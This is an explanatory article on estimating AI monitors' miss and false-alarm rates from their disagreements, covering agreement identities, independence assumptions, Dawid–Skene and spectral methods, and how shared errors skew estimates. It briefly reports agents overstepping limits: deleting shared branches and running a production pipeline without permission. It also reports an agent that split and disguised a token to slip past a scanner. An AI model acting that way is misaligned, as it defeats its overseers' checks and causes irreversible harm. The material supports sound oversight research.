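# Using disagreement between AI monitors to estimate their error rates and find what they miss

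## What is a monitor, and what does it mean when two monitors disagree?

An AI monitor is a model or program that reads what another AI system writes or does and judges whether something is wrong. Companies use monitors because AI systems now produce more text, code and computer commands than people can read. Monitors make mistakes, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how often. People usually measure this by comparing a monitor's verdicts with the correct answers, but often nobody has those answers. Researchers have therefore asked what they can learn by running two or more monitors on the same cases and counting how often their verdicts conflict.

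### A monitor at work

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that can replace the programmer's approval. Before a potentially risky command runs, a second language model receives the programmer's messages and the agent's commands so far, then allows or blocks the new command. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from this monitor because a persuasive one might lead it to a wrong decision. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a programmer asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. A monitor should block that command because the programmer may have meant only the copies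 on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

Some monitors read a whole session instead of one command at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company built one. During internal use, a scanner blocked an agent because its command contained an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The agent split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rebuilt the token while its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in one place. A blind spot is a kind of failure that a monitor regularly misses, and this scanner had one for tokens split into pieces. OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the entire session and can halt it.

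Monitors err in two directions. A miss is a harmful case that the monitor passes as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test of 22 language models as monitors, use the standard definitions of the two rates:

miss rate = harmful cases passed ÷ all harmful cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

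Reducing a monitor's misses usually increases its false alarms, and vice versa. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor is a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

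A monitor's overall error rate, the share of all cases it gets wrong, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are in fact harmful:

error rate = base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with Anthropic's figures would err on about 0.42% of commands. A monitor that approved everything would be useless, yet it would err on only 0.1%. When harm is rare, the overall error rate consists mostly of false alarms. This matters because disagreement between monitors gives direct evidence about the overall error rate but only indirect evidence about misses.

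### Why the right answers are often missing

Ground truth is the correct verdict on a case, established without relying on the monitors. It is scarce partly because harmful actions are rare. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. To add another case, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to catch and label it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to read about 52,000 commands to find another 52.

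Human checking can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were trying to get work done, and a careful auditor would surely do better, but monitors are meant to replace careful auditing because it is expensive.

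The checker cannot judge some cases at all. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that people delegate some tasks because they don't know how to do them, which also makes the work hard for them to check. Using another AI system to check it leaves the same problem, because that system's judgments also need checking.

Researchers can work around the shortage by constructing cases whose answers they know. Yang and colleagues assembled 3,010 examples, half of them harmful, and paired each harmful example with a harmless response to the same request. For their subtlest category, in which a model exploits a loophole in how others will evaluate it, they counted an example as harmful only if two experts agreed. They also dropped tasks that did not yield a clear pair. These choices make the labels trustworthy but the cases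 more clear-cut than real traffic. A constructed test is also limited to the kinds of failure its makers had thought of or already seen.

### What disagreement proves

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the British AI-safety organisation Apollo Research asked several leading models to score the same coding session for severity from 1 to 10. The agent in the session was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline without permission, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. One model scored the session 2, two scored it 5, one scored it 6 and three scored it 7. The reference score was 8. It came from a more elaborate chain of models, which Apollo had adjusted until it matched staff judgment in 99 cases out of 100.

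A threshold turns such scores into yes-or-no verdicts. If a score of 7 or more counts as harmful, three of the seven models flag the session and four pass it. At a threshold of 5, six flag it. At 8, all seven pass it, and all seven are wrong by Apollo's reference. Some of the disagreement is about where to draw the line, since even the model that gave a 2 had noticed the violation. The argument that follows assumes that each case has one correct verdict, which may not hold for borderline cases.

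Take two monitors, each of which calls every case either harmful or harmless. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which their verdicts differ. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, and let e₁₂ be their joint error rate, the share of cases on which both are wrong. If both are wrong about a case, they have given the same verdict, because only one wrong verdict is available. So they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone. The first is wrong alone on e₁ − e₁₂ of the cases, and the second on e₂ − e₁₂. Adding these gives

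disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × e₁₂

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gives the same identity for the agreement rate, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × e₁₂. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds however accurate the monitors are and however their mistakes are related.

Anthropic's experiment supplies real numbers to try it on, because the company also ran its automatic monitor on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Here the human testers, pooled together, serve as the other monitor:

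| | Automatic monitor blocked | Automatic monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human refused | 137 | 6 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 |

Every command was dangerous, so every error was a miss. The humans missed 910 commands and the automatic monitor missed 116, including 110 that both missed. The identity gives 910 + 116 − 2 × 110 = 806, which matches the table, where the verdicts differed on 800 + 6 commands.

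Someone who has both sets of verdicts but doesn't know that the commands were dangerous can still count the 806 disagreements, a rate of 76.5%. A joint error rate cannot be below zero, so the two error rates must sum to at least 76.5%. The worse reviewer must be wrong on at least half that share, or 38% of cases. This bound is correct but loose, since the humans actually missed 86%. It also doesn't show which reviewer is worse, because the verdicts would look the same if the automatic monitor had raised 800 false alarms.

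The disagreement rate sets no matching upper limit on the monitors' error rates. Suppose two monitors have equal error rates and disagree on 10% of cases. If they never err together, each is wrong 5% of the time. If they err together on 20% of cases, each is wrong 25% of the time. If they are wrong on every case where they agree, each is wrong 95% of the time. Conversely, Jiang and Baek (2022) note in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that two models with the same error rate can disagree at any rate from zero up to twice that error rate.

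Corrada-Emmanuel points out that a single disagreement shows that at least one of two judges is imperfect, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any score for the pair. Two monitors that approve everything will agree on every case and miss every harmful one. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee that their agreement is correct either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 language models contradicted the human reference answer on 38 questions in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third.

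Two monitors' error rates can differ by at most the rate at which the monitors disagree. If someone has measured one monitor's error rate at 3%, and a new monitor disagrees with it on 2% of the same cases, the new one errs on between 1% and 5% of them. But this calculation requires someone to have checked the first monitor against ground truth.

### Three things people mean by "independent"

Estimating the monitors' error rates from their disagreement depends on the joint error rate, which nobody can observe without ground truth. Researchers therefore usually assume that the monitors are independent, but "independent" has at least three meanings in this literature.

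Calling two monitors independent can mean that different people built them, that they use different methods or read different material (one might read an agent's commands and another its written reasoning), or that their errors are independent. Errors are independent if, once the true verdict on a case is known, learning that one monitor got it wrong gives no information about whether the other did. The calculations require independent errors. The share of harmful cases that both monitors miss is then the product of their miss rates, and the same goes for false alarms, so the joint error rate is no longer a separate unknown. With three such monitors, all better than chance, Platanios and colleagues can solve for each one's error rate exactly.

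Monitors built by different teams and with different methods may make independent errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that judges from different providers still share mistakes. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if they were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even across two different kinds of judge.

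The usual measure of this overlap is phi, the correlation between two monitors' errors when each case counts as 1 if the monitor is wrong and 0 if it is right:

phi = (e₁₂ − e₁ × e₂) ÷ √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) gives an equivalent formula using the four counts in a table like the one above. Phi is zero when the monitors err together exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. It reaches 1 only if both monitors fail on exactly the same cases.

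In Anthropic's experiment, phi is about 0.09. This is less negligible than it looks, because phi cannot get near 1 when two error rates are far apart, and its maximum for these two is about 0.14. The effect is easier to see in the 116 commands that the automatic monitor let through. If the errors had been independent, humans would have refused about 16 of those commands, but they refused 6.

Phi can also mislead in the other direction when it is computed over harmful and harmless cases together. Suppose half the cases are harmful, and two monitors each miss 40% of the harmful cases and raise false alarms on 2% of the harmless ones, with independent errors within each group. Phi over the whole set is still about 0.22, because both monitors make more errors on harmful cases. A positive phi is therefore weak evidence of a shared defect unless it is computed separately for each group.

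### Two hopes

People want to use disagreement for two purposes. The first is to estimate how often monitors are wrong from their verdicts alone. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) trained two models separately and used their disagreement on unlabelled data to estimate error. The identity relates one known number, the disagreement rate, to three unknown ones, so any estimate of the error rates also needs an assumption or some checked cases.

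Disagreement between monitors might also help find new kinds of failure. Before releasing a model, developers test it for the failures they can think of, but real use turns up others. For example, OpenAI's existing tests did not capture the long-running model splitting the token. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, calls such failures "unknown unknowns" and looks for them in how users respond to a model. Similarly, if one monitor flags a session and another passes it, a person can read that session and may find a kind of failure that no test covered.

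Using disagreement to find missed failures requires fewer assumptions than using it to estimate error rates. Reviewers need time to read the disputed cases, but they don't need to know the monitors' error rates or assume that the errors are independent. At least one monitor has to flag the failure, though. If all the monitors miss the same kind of failure, they all pass the case, and there is no disagreement to prompt a review.

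## Can error rates be calculated from agreement alone?

Without any assumptions, monitors' verdicts set a minimum for their combined errors and can rule out some claims about how accurate the monitors are. A user can learn more by making assumptions about the monitors. For example, if their errors are independent, three monitors are enough to calculate every error rate.

### Ruling out accuracy claims without assumptions

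*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from a minimum accuracy that the user sets, such as at least 50% correct on each kind of case. A program checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the judges could have met that minimum. If no key allows it, at least one judge must have fallen short, and the program raises an alarm. As long as each case has a correct answer, the alarm is never wrong, because the program doesn't guess which key is right or how the judges' mistakes are related.

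Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbots' answers to the same question and decide which is better or call a tie. The two judges in his example are OpenAI's GPT-4 and the researchers who created the benchmark. He merged the researchers' votes into one verdict per comparison.

| | GPT-4: A | GPT-4: B | GPT-4: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
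| Researchers: A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Researchers: B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Researchers: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

Twenty-five questions with three possible answers have about 847 billion answer keys. The simplest version of the method uses only the number of As, Bs and ties in a key, which leaves 351 combinations. The program checks each combination using the fact that a judge cannot be right about A more often than it answered A. For example, GPT-4 answered A only 4 times, so if all 25 correct answers were A, it could be right on at most 4 of them, or 16%, and that combination would fail a 50% requirement. The alarm should sound only if all 351 combinations fail.

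Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they do all fail at 50%, and a longer paper by Corrada-Emmanuel on the same example gives the trigger as 46%. Both figures are mistaken, as the table shows. Suppose that GPT-4's verdicts are all correct. The researchers are then right on 3 of the 4 As, 10 of the 18 Bs (56%) and all 3 ties. Both judges meet the 50% requirement under this key, so there are no grounds for an alarm.

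The method does work for a stricter requirement, such as 70%. The key can then contain at most 5 As, because GPT-4 answered A only 4 times and 4 out of 6 is below 70%. By the same reasoning, it can contain at most 14 Bs and 4 ties. These limits allow at most 23 answers, but there are 25 questions, so no key fits and the alarm sounds. The same happens for any requirement above two-thirds.

If the alarm does not go off, that is only weak evidence that the judges are good. Corrada-Emmanuel also compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of other human experts. By that standard, the researchers were right on only 25% of the As and GPT-4 on only 14% of the ties. Each judge was therefore below 50% on one kind of answer, but the alarm could not prove this from their verdicts alone.

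For monitors that only flag or pass, the check on totals becomes a simple rule. Suppose each monitor must be right on at least a share r of the harmful cases and a share r of the harmless ones. A monitor cannot be right about more harmful cases than it flagged, so the number of harmful cases is at most the smaller of the two flag counts divided by r. Likewise, the number of harmless cases is at most the smaller of the two pass counts divided by r. These limits must add up to at least the total number of cases, which requires that

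difference between the two flag rates ≤ 1 − r

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 permission requests, the human testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the automatic monitor blocked 89.0%. The difference is 75.4 percentage points, so r is at most 24.6%. Someone who didn't know that the commands were dangerous could still conclude that at least one of the reviewers was right on less than a quarter of the dangerous commands or less than a quarter of the safe ones.

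Totals can also hide a conflict. If two monitors each flag half the cases but never the same ones, their flag rates are identical and the rule detects no conflict. The case-by-case record shows that they disagree on every case, so they cannot both be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel's method has further steps that use this record.

The alarm cannot identify which judge is faulty. If the researchers' verdicts are used as the answer key, GPT-4 caught only 3 of the 10 ties, but if GPT-4's verdicts are used, the researchers did badly. Like the disagreement rate, the alarm cannot detect judges who agree on a wrong answer. It may also go off because the question has no correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel compares such alarms to smoke alarms, which don't find the cause of a fire or put it out.

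Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests using them to build benchmarks. Researchers often make an answer key from the votes of experts who disagree, and report only how often the experts agreed. He suggests that they also report the highest accuracy that every expert could have reached on every kind of answer. For the two judges in his example, that figure is 67%.

### Three judges with independent errors

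To get an actual error rate for each judge, researchers usually add the assumption of independent errors. Platanios and colleagues show how far this goes with three judges. They start from the identity for the agreement rate of judges i and j, written aᵢⱼ, and replace the joint error rate with the product of the two error rates:

aᵢⱼ = 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2 × eᵢ × eⱼ

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factors neatly:

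2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ) × (1 − 2eⱼ)

The quantity 1 − 2e measures a judge's advantage over a coin toss. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge who guesses and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. Two judges provide one equation with two unknowns. A third judge makes three pairs, so there are three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only judge 1's error rate:

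(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the true error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The advantages are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Someone who sees only these agreement rates can compute 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is judge 1's advantage, so judge 1's error rate is 10%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives advantages of 0.6 for judge 2 and 0.4 for judge 3, so their error rates are 20% and 30%.

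The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Three judges that bad would agree with one another exactly as often as the good ones, so no amount of data on agreement can distinguish the two cases. Platanios and colleagues therefore assume that every judge is wrong less than half the time. In this example, knowing this about one judge would be enough, because all three advantages must have the same sign.

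The formula needs many cases to give accurate estimates. With 500 cases, two judges whose true agreement rate is 62% could easily agree on only 60% by chance. If this happens with judges 2 and 3 and the other two agreement rates stay the same, the estimated error rates change from 10%, 20% and 30% to 6%, 23% and 32%. The problem is worst when one judge is close to guessing, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

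Platanios and colleagues tried the formula on classifiers from NELL, a program that learned to sort phrases into categories such as rivers and diseases. One classifier used the adjectives that appear with a phrase, another used the verbs, and a third used the surrounding words. The classifiers judged about 20,000 phrases in each of 15 categories. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Some estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers' errors were not independent.

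There is also a difficulty in the formula itself. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, objects that it rests on an impossible factorization. The objection has force because the formula multiplies overall error rates, whereas independence holds, at best, among harmful cases and among harmless cases taken separately. When it does hold separately, the joint error rate of two monitors exceeds the product of their overall error rates by

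base rate × (1 − base rate) × (miss rate₁ − false alarm rate₁) × (miss rate₂ − false alarm rate₂)

The excess disappears only if one of the monitors misses harmful cases at the same rate as it flags harmless ones. In the earlier example, half the cases are harmful, and each monitor misses 40% of them and flags 2% of the harmless ones. If a third monitor with the same rates is added, the formula gives an error rate of about 15% for each monitor, but each is wrong on 21% of cases.

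### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

When harm is rare, a monitor can have a low overall error rate despite many misses, like the one that approved everything. Doctors, like monitors, often judge cases for which nobody has a definitive answer. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes three experienced readers who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

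| Who reported thickening | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

The three-judge formula gives overall error rates of 2.1%, 4.8% and 2.0% for these counts. Walter and Irwig fitted a model with a separate miss rate and false alarm rate for each reader. It estimates that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the men with thickening, while their false alarm rates were only 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. The overall error rates are low despite the many misses because only an estimated 5.4% of the men had thickening.

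Walter and Irwig used a latent class model, which treats the true verdict on each case as unobserved and infers it together with the judges' error rates. The data can determine all these quantities only if they provide at least as many independent facts as there are unknowns. Each judge has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and there is one base rate, so three judges involve seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of cases showing each combination must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent facts. Two judges provide only three facts for five unknowns.

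Three judges provide no spare data for testing the model, because seven unknowns can usually be made to fit seven facts whether or not the errors are independent. Walter and Irwig note that their results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors. With a fourth judge, there are 15 facts and nine unknowns, and the extra facts can be used to check whether independence fits the data. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five judges, since the amount of calculation grows quickly as judges are added.

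### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The usual way to fit a model of this kind comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patient records, and in one of their examples five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Anyone who knew the true verdicts could count each judge's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out which verdicts were probably true, but neither is known at the start. The algorithm therefore begins with a guess and alternates between estimating the verdicts and estimating the error rates, using each to update the other. On the X-rays, it works as follows.

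1. Give each X-ray a starting probability of showing thickening. A simple choice, which *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026) adopts in adapting the algorithm to another task, is to average the judges' answers. An X-ray that only reader 2 flagged starts at 33%, and one that readers 1 and 3 flagged starts at 67%.

2. Estimate the base rate and the error rates as if the probabilities were fractions of cases. An X-ray at 33% counts as one-third of a man with thickening and two-thirds of a healthy man. In total there are 96.3 men with thickening, a base rate of 5.7%. Reader 2 passed 27.3 of them, a miss rate of 28%. Reader 2's false alarm rate is 2.9%, about twice that of the other readers.

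3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each X-ray. The score for thickening is the base rate multiplied, for each reader, by 1 minus the miss rate if the reader flagged the X-ray or by the miss rate if not. The score for health is 1 minus the base rate multiplied, for each reader, by the false alarm rate if the reader flagged it or by 1 minus that rate if not. The new probability is the first score divided by the sum of both. For an X-ray that only reader 2 flagged, the scores are 0.0053 and 0.0269, so the probability drops from 33% to 16%. For one that readers 1 and 3 flagged, it rises from 67% to 97%.

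4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. The two probabilities settle at about 6% and 99%, and the error rates settle at Walter and Irwig's figures.

Without seeing any diagnoses, the algorithm learned to discount warnings that only reader 2 raised. It could do this because reader 2 was alone much more often than the other readers. Majority voting would give every reader the same weight.

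Using majority votes to estimate error rates also makes judges look more accurate than they are. If the majority is right by definition, a case that two readers miss counts as a case with nothing to find. On the same X-rays, this method gives miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, roughly ten percentage points below the latent class estimates. Nobody knew the true diagnoses, so we can't tell from this example which set is closer to the truth. The latent class estimates are also uncertain because they rest on only about 90 men with thickening. Reader 2's estimated miss rate of 36%, for example, has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

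Each round of Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which they call "slow but sure", makes the estimates fit the verdicts at least as well as the round before. But the algorithm can stop at estimates that fit better than any similar ones without being the best overall, so the starting guess matters. Swapping the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" also gives a solution that fits equally well. Starting from the judges' votes normally leads to the solution in which most judges are better than chance.

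### Two monitors and two populations

Someone with only two monitors can make up for the lack of a third judge by running both monitors on two populations. Hui and Walter described this approach for medical tests in 1980, and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies it to machine learning. The two populations provide six independent facts, three each. If the monitors' error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two miss rates, two false alarm rates and two base rates.

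For example, suppose a company runs two monitors on 10,000 agent sessions from a routine project and 10,000 from a risky one, and gets these counts:

| | Routine project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 605 | 2,825 |
| Only monitor 1 flags | 1,095 | 1,675 |
| Only monitor 2 flags | 545 | 925 |
| Neither flags | 7,755 | 4,575 |

Monitor 1 flags 17% of the routine sessions and 45% of the risky ones. Since its error rates are the same in both, the increase must come from a higher base rate of harmful sessions. Monitor 2's flag rate rises from 11.5% to 37.5% for the same reason. These flag rates, together with how often both monitors flag the same session, determine all six unknowns. The base rates are 10% and 50%. Monitor 1 misses 20% of harmful sessions and flags 10% of harmless ones, and monitor 2 misses 30% and flags 5%. The only other solution swaps the harmful and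 harmless labels, which would make both monitors worse than chance.

The method needs the two base rates to differ, because a second population with the same base rate would add no new information. It also needs errors to be independent and error rates to be the same in both populations. The last condition is hard to guarantee. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast cancer screening, where error rates may depend on a woman's age because breast tissue changes. A monitor might similarly miss more on a risky project if the harmful actions there are subtler.

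Slote and Lee tested the method on UCI Adult, a standard set of US census records where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained two models on different columns of the data and used women and men as the two populations. The method estimated false alarm rates of 0.8% and 1.0%, but the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%. It estimated miss rates of 39% and 21%, but the true rates were 55% and 48%. None of the 95% intervals for these rates contained the true value. This is probably because the models' error rates differed between women and men, or their errors overlapped, or both.

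The estimates were closer in a second test, on 369 breast tumours. The actual false alarm rates were 3.1% and 13.2%, and the method estimated 4.4% and 10.1%. Its estimate of one miss rate was almost exact, and the other was ten percentage points too high. But this data had no natural populations, so Slote and Lee used a statistical procedure to divide the tumours into two groups. The method overestimated the share of malignant tumours in one group by 18 percentage points.

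### The spectral method

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid the Dawid–Skene algorithm's dependence on a starting guess. Their method uses the covariance of each pair of judges. Here that means the share of cases that both judges flag, minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts were unrelated. If their errors are independent within each group, the judges flag the same cases only because both respond to real harm, and the covariance is

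base rate × (1 − base rate) × sᵢ × sⱼ

where s is 1 minus a judge's miss rate and false alarm rate. A perfect judge has an s of 1 and a judge who flags cases at random has an s of 0.

As in the three-judge formula, the covariance of two judges' verdicts is a product of one number per judge. This also holds when misses and false alarms occur at different rates. Ten judges have 45 covariances that depend on only ten numbers, so there is plenty of data to average out the noise. The covariances form a matrix that has rank one apart from its diagonal. The ten numbers come from the matrix's main eigenvector, and methods that use eigenvectors are called spectral.

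The covariances alone don't reveal the base rate, because a higher s and a more extreme base rate can produce the same product. Jaffe and colleagues get it from a similar quantity for sets of three judges, which contains an additional factor of 1 − 2 × base rate. The remaining steps are simple:

false alarm rate = flag rate − base rate × s

miss rate = 1 − s − false alarm rate

On the X-rays, reader 1 has a flag rate of 5.2% and an s of 0.754. With a base rate of 5.4%, the false alarm rate is 1.1% and the miss rate is 23.5%. Walter and Irwig's model gives the same rates. With three judges, the two methods use the same seven facts, so they should agree. The spectral method is most useful with many judges, where it is quick and gives a good starting point for the Dawid–Skene algorithm.

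Jaffe and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of cases grows, if errors are independent and more than half the monitors are better than chance. Even a monitor that catches only 10% of harmful cases is better than chance if it flags fewer than 10% of harmless ones.

The method's estimates are less reliable when harm is rare. To calculate the share of harmful cases that a judge catches, the method multiplies an estimated quantity by √[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate], which also multiplies any error in that quantity. The multiplier is 3 when one case in ten is harmful and about 32 when one in 1,000 is. Jaffe and colleagues note that their estimates become unstable when nearly all cases are of one kind, and one of their two ways of finding the base rate requires the user to rule out such extremes beforehand. Any method would have difficulty with rare harm,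 since even checked cases give only a rough miss rate when few of them are harmful.

### How close the estimates come

The independence assumption does better in another test on the same UCI Adult records. NTQR's *Tutorial*, the guide to a software package for this kind of calculation, tests the calculation on three neural networks that sorted 22,373 records into two classes. The rarer class made up 9.4% of the records. Assuming independent errors, the calculation also estimated that share at 9.4%, while majority voting gave 31.6%.

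Majority voting did so badly because each network wrongly put about a third of the common class into the rare one. A majority of the networks chose the rare class for 7,080 records, but only 1,840 of those belonged there. If harm was rare and the members of a monitoring panel raised many false alarms, most of the cases the majority flagged would also be wrongly flagged.

The exact match on the base rate makes the method look better than it was. NTQR's guide uses this run, chosen from 100 because it was "particularly good". The estimates of the networks' miss rates were much less accurate. Solving the equations for this run gives 23%, 22% and 22%, but the true rates were 24%, 16% and 29%, so three quite different networks looked almost equally reliable.

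Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, describes a similar test in which four neural networks used US census records to predict whether people had a job. To make the networks' errors nearly independent, he trained networks of the same design on separate sets of records and gave each one three pieces of information that the others didn't get. One network was given marital status, citizenship and hearing difficulties, for example, and another was given military service, place of birth and sight difficulties. He tried about 100 random ways of dividing up the information before choosing one. The remaining correlation between the networks' errors was about a tenth of what networks with identical errors would have shown.

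The following results are for three of the networks on 20,000 records. A miss is a person without a job whom the network classified as employed.

| | True value | Assuming independence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a job | 10.0% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Miss rates | 50%, 40%, 31% | 51%, 39%, 25% | 51%, 18%, 15% |
| False alarm rates | 10%, 30%, 29% | 11%, 30%, 29% | 7%, 22%, 22% |

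Five of the six estimated error rates are within about a percentage point of the truth, and the other is six points too low. Majority voting puts two of the miss rates at half their true value or less. But the networks were not very accurate, because keeping their errors nearly independent meant giving each one very little information. Corrada-Emmanuel could also confirm that the errors were nearly independent only because he had the correct answers, which a company that needs to estimate its monitors' error rates this way doesn't have.

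NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* also tested the assumption on language models, on a small scale. It used three older models, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo, to check 281 arithmetic solutions by another model. Its only step to make their errors independent was to choose models from different companies. 84.3% of the solutions were wrong. Gemini Pro recognised 9% of the wrong ones, Mistral Large 11% and GPT-4-Turbo 89%.

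Two of the three judges therefore missed nearly all of the errors, and a majority called only 16% of the solutions wrong. NTQR gives 84.0% for majority voting, but that figure assumes that the majority is always mistaken. The calculation based on independence estimated that 77.6% of the solutions were wrong, and that the three models recognised 8%, 13% and 93% of the wrong solutions. It therefore correctly identified the one model that was good at finding errors, even though the majority disagreed with that model.

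The calculation also estimated that Mistral Large was right about 103.6% of the correct solutions, which is impossible. The true figure was 97.7%. Corrada-Emmanuel considers such failures an advantage over majority voting, whose estimates always look plausible however wrong they are. In his 2023 paper, he uses impossible values to reject groups of judges whose errors are too correlated. With few cases, though, chance alone can produce an impossible value. Only 44 of the 281 solutions were correct, and the true rate was already close to 100%, so a small fluctuation could have pushed the estimate over.

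He also proposes a stricter check. A true error rate on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 27 out of 237, but the solution contains a square root. If the root doesn't simplify to a ratio, the errors on that test were not exactly independent. The UCI Adult run fails this check, and so will almost any real test, because the correlation between errors on a finite set of cases is seldom exactly zero. Failing the check doesn't show whether the correlation is large enough to matter. The looser check for impossible values can miss estimates that are wrong by enough to matter. Every estimated rate in the UCI Adult run was possible, but two of the three miss rates were about six points off.

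## What happens to the calculation when monitors share mistakes?

Suppose three monitors are each wrong on 20% of cases, and phi is 0.4 for every pair. If their errors were independent, two of them would be wrong together on 4% of cases. With a phi of 0.4, they are wrong together on 10.4%:

joint error rate = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.104

Each pair then agrees on 80.8% of cases. Someone who puts these agreement rates into the three-judge formula gets an advantage over a coin toss of √0.616, or about 0.785, which corresponds to an error rate of 10.8%. The monitors actually make almost twice as many mistakes. The gap widens as their errors overlap more:

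| Phi for every pair | Agreement rate | Estimated error rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 74.4% | 15.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.8% | 10.8% |
| 0.6 | 87.2% | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% | 3.3% |

Rearranging the identity for the disagreement rate shows where the missing errors went:

average error rate of two monitors = ½ × disagreement rate + joint error rate

The monitors disagree on 19.2% of cases, so the first term, half the disagreement rate, is 9.6%. The second term, the share of cases both monitors get wrong, is 10.4%, but the formula assumes independence and puts it at only 1.2%. Two monitors that make the same mistake agree with each other, and the formula counts nearly all agreement as both being right. Some cases are hard for every monitor, so the formula usually underestimates their error rates. It would overestimate them if the monitors' errors overlapped less than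 independence predicts.

Shared mistakes can make the formula underestimate some monitors' error rates and overestimate others'. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 share mistakes, with a phi of 0.4, and monitor 3's errors are independent of theirs. Each monitor is wrong on 20% of cases, but the formula gives 10.8% for monitors 1 and 2 and 27.1% for monitor 3. A company that used these estimates to drop its worst monitor would drop monitor 3, the only one that doesn't share the others' mistakes.

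### Why more monitors do not solve the problem

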